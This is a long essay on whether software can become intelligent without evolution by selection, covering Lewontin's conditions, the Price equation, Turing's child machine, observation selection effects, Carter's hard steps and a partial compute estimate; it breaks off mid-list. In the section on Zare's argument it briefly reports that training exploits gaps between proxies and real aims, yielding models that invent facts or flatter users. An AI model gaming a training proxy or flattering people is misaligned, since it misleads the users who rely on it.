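# Whether software can become intelligent without evolution by selection

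## What evolution by selection requires, and what counts as intelligence here

Evolution by natural selection is change in a population that happens because some members leave more offspring than others and offspring resemble their parents. Over billions of years it produced eyes, wings, immune systems and brains, including every intelligence that existed before computers. Biological intelligence came from replication (making new entities that resemble the ones they came from), mutation (random changes during copying) and selection pressure. Many people find it natural to infer that a program could become intelligent only at the end of a long line of programs that replicated, mutated and competed.

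Most biologists would agree that existing intelligence is a product of evolution by selection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) put this strongly in *Evolution as Algorithm*, writing that randomness and selection together build a branching structure that "bears as its fruit all the intelligence that exists".

The fact that all known intelligence evolved does not show that intelligence requires evolution. Until the 1950s, every diamond anyone had handled came from the ground or a meteorite, and had formed under great heat and pressure over a very long time. Industrial chemists then used heat and pressure to make diamonds quickly in a press, and they also learned to grow diamond from gas at low pressure. Some parts of the natural process had mattered, and others were incidental. To find out which parts of evolution matter for intelligence, we first need a list of the parts.

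### Lewontin's three conditions

Perhaps the most widely cited list is the work of a geneticist. Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

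While all three hold, the population evolves. Biologists shorten them to variation, differences in fitness, and heritability.

The requirements are few, and they don't include genes, scarcity or organisms. Lewontin points out that the resemblance between parent and offspring could come through culture just as well as chromosomes. Two strains of bacteria growing in a surplus of broth meet the conditions if one divides faster, because that strain makes up a growing share of the total. Lewontin also describes test-tube experiments without organisms, in which the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues combined RNA (a chemical relative of DNA), its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying mistakes produced mutant RNAs, some of which copied faster than the original. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, the ordinary type took 4.1 minutes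 to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that began as one molecule in a thousand would outnumber the ordinary type within 41 minutes, if the supplies lasted.

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the third principle is too strong, because only the trait has to be heritable, not fitness. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height then stops affecting reproduction. He also notes that offspring need not be close copies, as long as they resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation.

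The three conditions require variation but not mutation in particular, although the everyday argument treats mutation as essential. Variation can come from blind mutation, sexual recombination, or deliberate changes by someone who has an idea about what to improve. Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to require that variation be random, since selection can act on variants that already lean in a useful direction, but he adds that selection may then explain less of the result. This matters for software because a population can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still owe most of what it achieves to a clever process that proposes the variants.

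### Why the material does not matter

Nothing so far rules out a population of programs. Dennett gave the general reason in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), which treats natural selection as a large family of algorithms. An algorithm, in his sense, is a formal procedure with three features. It works in any material that permits the steps (substrate neutrality), just as long division works equally well in pencil or in skywriting. Each step takes so little intelligence that a simple machine can carry it out. And the procedure always yields a certain sort of result if there are no mistakes in the steps.

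Dennett's best example of substrate neutrality comes from metallurgy. A blacksmith strengthens a blade by repeatedly heating it and letting it cool, because each round of heating breaks up some badly arranged crystals and lets them settle in a better arrangement. Computer scientists used that explanation to build a general search method, simulated annealing, in which a program repeatedly loosens and rebuilds a data structure until it finds a good one. Dennett argues that Darwin's explanation can also apply outside biology. Darwin's own work gives this some support, since he worked out natural selection while holding mistaken ideas about the mechanism of heredity.

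Substrate neutrality gives a reason to think that software can evolve by selection. This conclusion is weaker than the everyday argument needs, because it leaves open whether a quite different algorithm could produce the same result.

### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a way to write the bookkeeping of evolution in one line. Take a population in which each parent has some measurable trait *z*: height, or for a program its score on a test. Let *w* be the parent's relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the average number. Let Δ*z* be the difference between the average trait value of its offspring and its own. The change in the population's average is then

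Δ(mean *z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

where Cov stands for covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together) and E for the average over parents. Andy Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission. The derivation takes three lines of algebra. The offspring average is the average of *w*(*z* + Δ*z*), because each parent counts in proportion to its offspring. Subtract the parents' average, remember that *w* averages to one, and the two terms drop out.

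For example, two of four programs might have trait value 1 and leave one copy each, while the other two have trait value 2 and leave two copies each.

| Program | Trait *z* | Offspring | Relative fitness *w* | *w* × *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 5/3 |

The covariance is the mean of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two means, or 5/3 − 3/2 = 1/6. If copying is faithful, every Δ*z* is zero and the average rises by 1/6, from 1.5 to about 1.67. Counting the offspring directly gives the same average, since the six values are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and their sum of 10 divided by 6 is about 1.67.

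Now suppose that the better programs leave as many offspring as before, but every offspring reverts to the old mean of 1.5. The selection term is still 1/6. The transmission term is −1/6, because the offspring of C and D lose half a point each and outnumber the offspring of A and B, which gain half a point each. The average stays at 1.5. If offspring move only halfway back to the mean, the transmission term is −1/12 and the average rises by 1/12. Even if programs compete in every generation, the average does not improve when the winners' advantage does not pass to their offspring.

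Some theorists find the equation empty. Gardner reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, since a prediction also needs a model of who will reproduce and why. He thinks it is valuable as a definition of selection that applies outside biology as well as within it. The question about software requires such a definition first. We can then ask anyone who claims that a training method "is really" selection what the parents are, what the offspring are, and what corresponds to *w*.

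### How much information copying can preserve

Faithful transmission also sets a limit on size. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked this out in 1971 for self-copying molecules, and the reasoning applies to any string of symbols. Suppose one master sequence of length *N* copies itself σ times as fast as all its mutants, and each symbol has a probability *u* of coming out wrong. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*uN*). The master sequence holds its ground only if its output of perfect copies exceeds what its rivals produce, which means that σe^(−*uN*) must be greater than 1. Rearranged, this gives the error threshold:

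maximum *N* ≈ ln σ / *u*

With a tenfold advantage (σ = 10) and one error per hundred symbols, the limit is about 2.3/0.01, or 230 symbols. Beyond that length, mutation destroys the sequence faster than selection can restore it. Increasing the advantage to σ = 100 only doubles the limit to 460, while reducing the error rate to one per thousand symbols raises it tenfold to 2,300. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, a paper on the origin of life, gives a limit of about 100 symbols for a 1 percent error rate, which corresponds to a smaller advantage.

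Eigen's formula is too strict where many mutations do no harm. Nobuto Takeuchi, Petrus Poorthuis and Paulien Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, simulated RNA sequences of 76 symbols, with a tenfold advantage for those that folded into the right shape. The formula would put the breakdown at an error rate of 3 percent. In their simulation, about 40 percent of single changes left the shape intact, and the breakdown came between 4.5 and 4.8 percent. So harmless mutations raise the error rate that selection can tolerate, but not without limit. Claus Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, cautions that whether a threshold exists, and where, depends on how fitness varies from sequence to sequence, and that most of the literature assumes an unrealistically simple pattern, with a single peak and no lethal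 mutants.

Takeuchi and colleagues explain that the threshold creates a circular problem for early life. More accurate copying requires more elaborate molecular machinery, but the instructions for that machinery make the sequence too long for inaccurate copying to maintain. Programs avoid this problem because an ordinary computer copies files practically without error, so whoever runs an evolutionary experiment can choose the mutation rate. A high rate explores more variants but also scrambles more of what the population has already found.

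### Why the ingredients guarantee neither complexity nor intelligence

A population can satisfy Lewontin's conditions without changing. In Godfrey-Smith's example, individuals of medium height leave the most offspring, but some of those offspring are short or tall, and the two effects cancel exactly. Height varies, runs in families and affects fitness, yet the distribution of heights stays the same from one generation to the next.

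When a population does change, it may well become simpler. In an experiment reported in 1967, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman repeatedly transferred RNA to fresh tubes, which favoured the molecules that copied fastest. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83 percent of its original length. Most of a virus's genome is unnecessary in a test tube that supplies the copying enzyme, and shorter molecules copy sooner. Selection can work against intelligence in the same way, because a program with a planning routine takes longer to copy than one without it. If the routine adds a fifth to the copying time, it must produce at least a fifth more successful copies by some other route, or simpler relatives will displace the program. Whether it can do so depends on the environment, and planning is of no use in many environments.

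Selection acts on the variants that exist now, so a complicated ability can evolve only if small changes lead to it through intermediate forms, or stepping stones, that are already useful or at least do little harm. In *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, Richard Watson gives the example of an animal's legs. If the length of each leg varies separately, a taller animal needs several changes, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off than before. If all the legs lengthen together, one mutation gives a small, working improvement. Watson argues that past selection can set up such helpful correlations, so that evolution gets better at evolving, and he compares the process to learning in a neural network. His evidence comes from computer models. Even if he is right, a lineage must first have had the kind of past that produces these correlations.

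Luck also interferes with selection. Dennett imagines a knockout tournament in coin-tossing with 1,024 players. The winner is certain to have won ten tosses in a row, but is no more likely than anyone else to win the eleventh. In real populations, success depends on both skill and luck, and biologists call the part due to luck drift. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a single new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a chance of only about 2*s* of spreading through a large population. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage therefore disappears about 98 times in 100, usually within a few generations, while it is still rare. In small populations, drift can overwhelm weak selection.

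Drift also complicates the Price equation, since the covariance between trait and offspring can be positive by chance. Gardner's remedy is to read *w* as expected reproductive success, averaged over what might have happened. Godfrey-Smith, writing earlier against a similar proposal by the philosopher Samir Okasha, set the stricter requirement that differences in the trait must be part of the cause of differences in reproduction. Godfrey-Smith's version seems more useful for judging experiments with software, where an experimenter can often change the trait, rerun the program and see whether its success changes.

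Dennett concludes that although evolution is an algorithmic process that produced human beings, it does not follow that evolution is an algorithm *for* producing them. Selection reliably yields a tendency towards whatever reproduces well under the current conditions. Those conditions also have to stay stable for a while. For example, a tournament that switches from tennis to chess to golf to billiards may be won by a player who is good at none of them.

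### Who sets the standard

Lewontin's conditions don't distinguish between extrinsic and intrinsic selection. In extrinsic selection, an experimenter or breeder sets a score or goal, and candidates reproduce according to how well they meet it. Pigeon breeding works this way, and so do evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, vary them, and copy some in preference to others, usually by a scoring rule called the fitness function. In intrinsic selection, there is no score. Some entities persist and copy themselves more than others do, and their descendants fill the population. The bacteria in the broth are an example, as is nearly all life on Earth.

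Natural selection, then, is not directed toward intelligence, complexity, or even the survival of the species. The line between natural and artificial selection is not perfectly sharp, because an experimenter can shape the environment without setting a score, as Spiegelman's group did when they added the inhibitor. Godfrey-Smith goes further and holds that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology, where animals' own preferences often drive selection (peahens choosing peacocks, for instance). The distinction is still useful for the question about software, because a fitness function can contain its author's knowledge of what intelligence looks like, and the result is then weaker evidence of what selection can do unaided.

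Drift changes populations without selection of either kind. An engineer can also write a program from scratch, and a fixed rule can produce something elaborate, without rival versions ever competing.

### Turing's child machine

In 1867 an anonymous reviewer, quoted by Dennett, complained that Darwin's theory allowed a perfect machine to arise without anyone knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the reviewer understood the theory exactly but was wrong to dislike it. But if selection can work without knowledge, it can also work with it, and presumably faster.

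Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) compared a way of building an intelligent machine to evolution by selection. Turing guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need a program of no more than about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers could write it in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He expected the first child machine to be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. In Turing's comparison, the child machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

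Turing expected the process to go faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can judge sooner. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. This amounts to extrinsic selection with informed variation. If the experimenter keeps and revises only one machine at a time, there is hardly a population left, and the process begins to look like ordinary engineering.

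Turing also wrote that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted other channels, such as instructions in a symbolic language. The same limit applies to selection, where the only feedback a lineage gets is how many offspring it had. Gradient descent, which adjusts all of a model's numbers in the direction that most reduces its error, gets much more information from each trial.

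### What counts as intelligence

In this report, intelligence means the ability to reach goals or solve problems across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. It comes in degrees and does not imply consciousness. A thermostat has almost none because it reaches one goal in one kind of situation, while a crow that gets food in ways no crow has tried before has a fair amount.

This is close to the definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They also gave a formula, in which an agent's intelligence is the sum, over all computable environments, of its expected reward in each, weighted by 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, but an agent that does well only in a few of them scores low. The formula makes the idea precise, but nobody can calculate the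 sum exactly, because no procedure computes *K* in general.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to measuring skill in this way, because a designer can produce skill at almost any task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth, mostly because of its ancestors' long history of selection. Legg and Hutter's measure counts that skill regardless of its origin, while Chollet's treats it as prior knowledge and counts only what the foal learns afterward. The working definition follows Legg and Hutter in looking at what a system can do, but its clause about unfamiliar situations partly addresses Chollet's objection, since it excludes a vast table of stored answers that could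 not handle a new question.

### Three claims about necessity

People who say that intelligence needs evolution may be making any of three claims. The strongest, the simulation claim, is that someone would have to rerun something like the evolution of animals inside a computer, with large populations, rich environments and many generations. The next, the selection claim, is that replicating variants must compete at some point in the making of the system, though the population might be small, the run short and the score extrinsic. The weakest, the feedback claim, is only that making the system requires some process that improves performance by using the results of earlier performance. Such processes include selection, learning from reward, gradient descent and an engineer's revisions.

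The simulation claim implies the selection claim, which in turn implies the feedback claim, because a large simulated evolution includes selection and selection is a form of feedback. A single neural network that became intelligent through training, with no population of competing copies, would refute the simulation and selection claims but not the feedback claim. The history of life fits all three equally well, so it cannot decide between them.

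Two ways of defining "selection" too broadly would make the dispute pointless. The first is to count the evolution of the programmers. Human beings evolved, so every machine they build has natural selection somewhere in its causal past, and the selection claim would be true whatever anyone built. Dennett calls a product of natural selection that speeds up later design a "crane", and a human engineer would seem to qualify. To be worth testing, the claims have to concern how the system itself was made, not the ancestry of its makers. The second is to call all trial and error "selection", which makes the selection claim the same as the feedback claim. Lewontin's conditions prevent this by requiring a population whose members reproduce and pass on their differences. Some cases will still be borderline, and Godfrey-Smith has since argued that processes can be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree.

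## Life on Earth: what one evolved intelligence shows

Everyone in this dispute starts from the fact that selection, working without foresight, got from single cells to people in a little under four billion years. Some writers think this should encourage engineers, who do have foresight. Others think it suggests that only such a process can produce intelligence. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out the encouraging argument in much more detail, and the difficulty they met shows how little we can learn from a single planet.

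### The evolutionary argument for machine intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). Moravec thought that evolution and engineering face the same search problem. The number of ways to assemble a device grows exponentially with the number of its parts, so neither can try them all. A device with twelve parts and ten options for each has a trillion possible combinations. But a designer who settles three parts at a time, keeping each working subassembly, has to try only 4,000. Evolution built animals in stages, from amino acids to proteins, cells and organs, and engineers can work in stages too. Moravec concluded that if we find something in nature, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult.

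Moravec compared the situation to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but inventors struggled until they had engines with enough power for their weight. He believed the computers of his day were up to a million times too slow. He hoped machines might match people by the next decade, which was much too optimistic, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

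The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the reasoning as premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and his "defeaters" are things like a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines. He supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution needs no prior intelligence or forethought, so beings who have both should be able to produce intelligence much faster. He also notes that someone could resist this premise by holding that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complex for us ever to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both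 premises. That makes the second premise more plausible, but it doesn't settle the question about luck, because anyone who suspects extraordinary luck will now deny the first premise instead.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that earlier writers had conflated. Both start from the inference that, because human intelligence evolved, it was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. The first, the argument from problem difficulty, is that if blind evolution could produce intelligence without great difficulty, engineers can probably do so too, by whatever method they choose. The second, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom found that the computing power needed for a straightforward repeat was far out of reach, so the second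 argument depends on very large reductions from more efficient search.

The argument from problem difficulty avoids that drawback, but it requires some reason to think that engineers are good at this kind of problem, and the history of life can't provide one. Shulman and Bostrom add that too much confidence in engineers makes the argument pointless, because engineers that good would succeed even at things that are extremely difficult for evolution.

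### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

If either argument works, it shows that selection is sufficient for intelligence, but not that it is necessary. Shulman and Bostrom say directly that evolving a machine intelligence may be neither the only way to get one nor the easiest. Similarly, birds have feathers, but bats, insects and aeroplanes fly without them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imaginary aviation sceptic who argues that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds, so inventors may have to evolve flying machines too, with a large population and new blueprints after each generation of crashes. The Wright brothers instead succeeded by testing and revising their designs, a form of feedback that didn't require their gliders to reproduce.

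In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, for example, are hard for evolution but fairly easy for people. An upper bound limits how hard a problem can be, but showing that evolution is necessary would require something like the reverse, a reason why no easier method could work.

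The history of life on Earth gives no reason to think that engineers would need selection to create intelligence. Before engineers existed, intelligence could arise only without them, however many other routes might be open to them. It does provide some evidence against routes that need neither selection nor engineers, because some of those should have occurred in nature.

### Why our own existence is poor evidence

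Even the claim that selection is sufficient for intelligence needs care, because selection might succeed only with extreme luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop such brains. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and Moravec's useful intermediate stages are missing, so trial and error has to make enormous jumps, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level brains.

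The two scenarios look the same to the observers in them. Every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist. Shulman compares intelligence with biological sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so its presence is evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. Intelligence is different because we would find it on our own planet however hard it was to evolve.

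Suppose the universe contains a billion planets with life. On the Easy hypothesis, one in ten of them produces intelligent observers, and on the Hard hypothesis, one in a million does. Suppose also that each civilisation has the same number of members, and that we initially consider the two hypotheses equally likely.

We are observing Earth because intelligence evolved on it, so it is not a random pick from all the planets with life. If it were, the chance of finding intelligence on it would be 0.1 under Easy and 0.000001 under Hard, and the evidence would favour Easy by 100,000 to 1.

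Philosophers have two main rules for correcting the mistake. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which here means all evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
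| Planets with intelligent observers | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability before considering our existence | 50% | 50% |
| Share of observers who find that they evolved | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | 99.999% | 0.001% |

Under SSA, our existence doesn't favor either hypothesis, because a randomly chosen observer is certain to have evolved on both. Under SIA, Easy gets 100,000 times the weight because it contains 100,000 times as many observers, which gives the naive answer again.

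SIA and SSA disagree about whether your own existence counts as evidence. Shulman illustrates the case for SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one number from the directory if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. A defender of SSA can reply that you existed before the toss and might not have received a call, whereas nobody exists beforehand to find out whether they will be created.

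Each rule also has drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom note that with their original figure of 10^1000, SIA would outweigh other evidence even if that evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. Under SIA, we must also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we gave that idea any chance to begin with. SSA avoids these results, but its answers can depend on who belongs in the reference class, and philosophers have no agreed way of deciding that.

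The physicist Brandon Carter had made a similar argument about the origin of life in 1983. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) states it with Bayes' rule: Earth has life whether life starts easily or not, so both likelihoods are 1 and the prior doesn't change. It adds that Carter's analysis is open to the "problem of old evidence". If we are already certain of a fact, it has probability 1 on every hypothesis, and by that reasoning no well-known fact could ever support anything. The usual remedy is to ask what someone who didn't yet know the fact would have expected. Sonar can then count as evidence, since an observer on a random civilised planet might well find none, but the observer's own existence still can't, so the selection effect remains.

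### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Under SSA, we can learn from any feature in the history of life that observers didn't need in order to evolve. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent or 100 percent of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first. We can reason the same way about intelligent animals in other lineages, such as crows and octopuses, because humans didn't descend from them.

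The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved extensive central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a food bucket out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and may be comparable to the great apes.

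Octopuses, birds and mammals have similar abilities but differently structured brains. Moravec observed that the octopus brain forms a ring around the gullet, and that birds do their more advanced learning in forebrain regions that mammals lack. So selection seems to have produced complex learning several times by separate routes, a pattern biologists call convergent evolution.

Convergence is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the animals may share a lucky inheritance. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some equally obscure feature of the first nervous systems might have made intelligence possible later, and nervous systems evolved only once. The animals also share a planet, and the asteroid that ended the age of the large dinosaurs, for example, may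 have helped the ancestors of both crows and elephants. Crow intelligence also might not scale up, just as a chess program can beat any human player and still be useless for other tasks.

We have only one example of human-level intelligence. The last steps towards it may be hard, or the first species to reach it may take over the niche and prevent any others from doing so. In the second case, most civilisations would find no other such species on their planet even if the last steps were easy. Shulman leaves three possibilities open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between crows and people, or the ancestral nervous system was a lucky development.

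I put most weight on the evidence about the middle stage of the evolution of intelligence, from simple nervous systems to something like a crow. Selection can apparently produce this change without an extremely unlikely event. But all these animals evolved by selection, so they aren't evidence about whether any other process could do the same.

### Carter's hard steps

The timing of our arrival is also informative, even allowing for the selection effect. Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to appear on Earth as the Sun's lifetime allows, within a factor of two. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) retraces his reasoning. Biology and the burning of stars aren't directly related, so the typical time for intelligence to evolve could be far shorter than the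 Sun's lifetime, far longer, or about the same. Carter thought that about the same would be too much of a coincidence. If the typical time were far shorter, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He therefore concluded that it is far longer, which means that most planets like ours run out of time before intelligence evolves.

Carter proposed that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is against the odds within the allowed time. The mathematics is short. If a step has a small constant chance λ of happening per year, the chance that it has happened by time *t* is about λ*t*. For *n* such steps in a row, the chance is proportional to *t*^*n*. Now look only at planets where all the steps happened before the habitable period *T* ran out. The share of them that had finished by time *t* is

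(*t*/*T*)^*n*

Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so we appeared about 80 percent of the way through its habitable period. If evolving intelligence takes one hard step, 80 percent of the planets that succeed would have done so by this point. With seven hard steps, the share falls to 0.8^7, or 21 percent, and with twenty it is about 1 percent. Our appearing this early therefore makes a large number of hard steps unlikely.

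The λs have cancelled out, so we can't infer from the date how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only about the successes. A lock that normally takes a hundred hours and one that normally takes a million years will both seem to have taken fifteen or twenty minutes. They conclude that, on this model, at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

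Carter ruled out a short typical time for intelligence to evolve because he could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues question this step on geological grounds, proposing that we arrived late because the planet became suitable late. People need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history to date had passed. Complex cells and animals need less oxygen, but probably could not have appeared during the first 52 percent of that history.

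The usual candidates for hard steps, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, each seem to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer explanations other than difficulty. Rival lineages may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first success may have taken the available living space and kept later ones out. For instance, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately done much the same thing some 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, and if they had died out long ago, we might never have found out.

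Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. Their five candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, much as his model predicts. Their account also requires that the rise of oxygen was likely, since otherwise the hard steps would be geological. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) holds that their criticism reduced the impact of "Grabby Aliens", a model by Hanson and colleagues that rests on a disputed assumption about how evolution proceeds. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) presents Carter's account and that of Mills and colleagues as alternatives.

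This dispute has limited bearing on software, which doesn't need breathable air or complex cells. If Mills and colleagues are right, much of the four billion years passed before the environment was suitable, so the total overstates how hard it was to find a design for a brain. If Carter is right, the hard steps may well have been early ones that software doesn't need, like the origin of the genetic code. Intelligent software could still be hard to build if one of the hard steps was in the design of nervous systems, and the timing doesn't rule that out.

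### The case for necessity

Someone who believes that intelligence needs evolution can accept all of this and still point out that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence where there was none before. Perhaps it had some feature that engineering lacks, such as the absence of a set goal, selection itself, or life.

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, argues mainly from the fact that evolution produced the human brain without an objective. Engineers train today's language models on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they really want. For example, predicting the next word stands in for knowledge, and the approval of human raters stands in for helpfulness. A powerful training process will exploit any gap between the proxy and the real aim, and Zare blames this for models that invent facts or flatter their users. Zare therefore proposes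 the OMEGA Shift, in which researchers stop training systems towards a goal and build a computational ecology instead. Small programs would vary blindly and compete for a limited supply of energy, and those that ran out would disappear.

This argument for intrinsic selection is somewhat persuasive about what goes wrong with proxies, but it doesn't show that such selection is necessary for intelligence. Zare accepts that training on proxies has produced "systems of remarkable capability", and an unreliable system can still be intelligent. Animals also learn from proxies, which weakens the contrast with nature. Sweetness, for example, signals calories, but artificial sweeteners taste sweet while providing few or none.

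Zare concedes that the proposal's rule for handing out energy is "a designed selection criterion", though one that measures viability rather than obedience to a human goal. If the rule favours programs that process information well, the designer has reintroduced part of the human goal. Otherwise, there is no particular reason to expect intelligence, since selection can just as easily favour small size and speed, as it did with Spiegelman's RNA.

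In *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, an extract from his book on alien life, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum (2021) begins by granting that natural selection is not strictly the only way to get complex life. He imagines robot gazelles that know longer legs are better and redesign themselves accordingly. Random mutation is useful only to a process without foresight, so a species of good engineers could do without it.

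Kershenbaum does defend a set of constraints on any population of living things, designed or not. A robot that colonises a planet would still need varied offspring, some for swimming and some for flying. Its descendants would face trade-offs and compete, and some would exploit others if doing so gave them an advantage. These are good reasons to expect selection to return once designed machines copy themselves and compete for resources, but they concern what happens after somebody has built intelligent machines. Most of the constraints don't apply to a single program that never copies itself, and the argument doesn't rule out such a program being intelligent.

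Johannes Jaeger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that things matter to an organism because it must continually rebuild its own body or die. In their view, an organism has to pick out what is relevant in its surroundings before it can reason about anything, whereas an algorithm starts with a problem that somebody has already defined. They hold that even bacteria can find what is relevant, that no set of formal rules can fully capture this ability, and that organisms are therefore agents in a way that algorithms are not.

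If they are right, their result counts more against evolved software than against the idea that intelligence can be built. A program that evolved through a billion generations on an ordinary computer would still be an algorithm, so it would fail their test like any other program, but a self-maintaining cell that a chemist assembled from scratch would pass without any selection. They argue that intelligence requires being alive, and evolution matters to their argument only because it is how living things have come about so far.

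Their argument also concerns agency in a demanding sense, whereas the working definition of intelligence covers only what a system can do. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and leaves consciousness and understanding aside. But agency bears on what a system can do in unfamiliar situations, where nobody has defined the problem in advance. If algorithms can't work out what is relevant, they should fail in these situations however much computing power they have. Trained neural networks provide a way to test this.

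## Rerunning animal evolution on a computer: the estimated cost

Nobody has tried the rerun that the simulation claim calls for, but several people have estimated how much computing power it would take. If the amount is very large, anyone who accepts the claim should expect intelligent software to be a very long way off, though the claim could still be true.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start their estimate at the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers can skip most of what came before. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to recreate the chemistry that powers a cell. Starting there excludes most of the organisms that ever lived. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects.

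They then count neurons instead of animals. An evolutionary algorithm has to test every candidate, and the testing usually costs far more than the copying and mutating. To test an animal with a brain, a program presumably has to simulate how the brain develops, learns and behaves, and the cost of that depends on the number of neurons. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each of the 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5. That makes 10^24 neurons. The figure is deliberately generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
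2. Multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, or less than a ten-millionth of all neurons.
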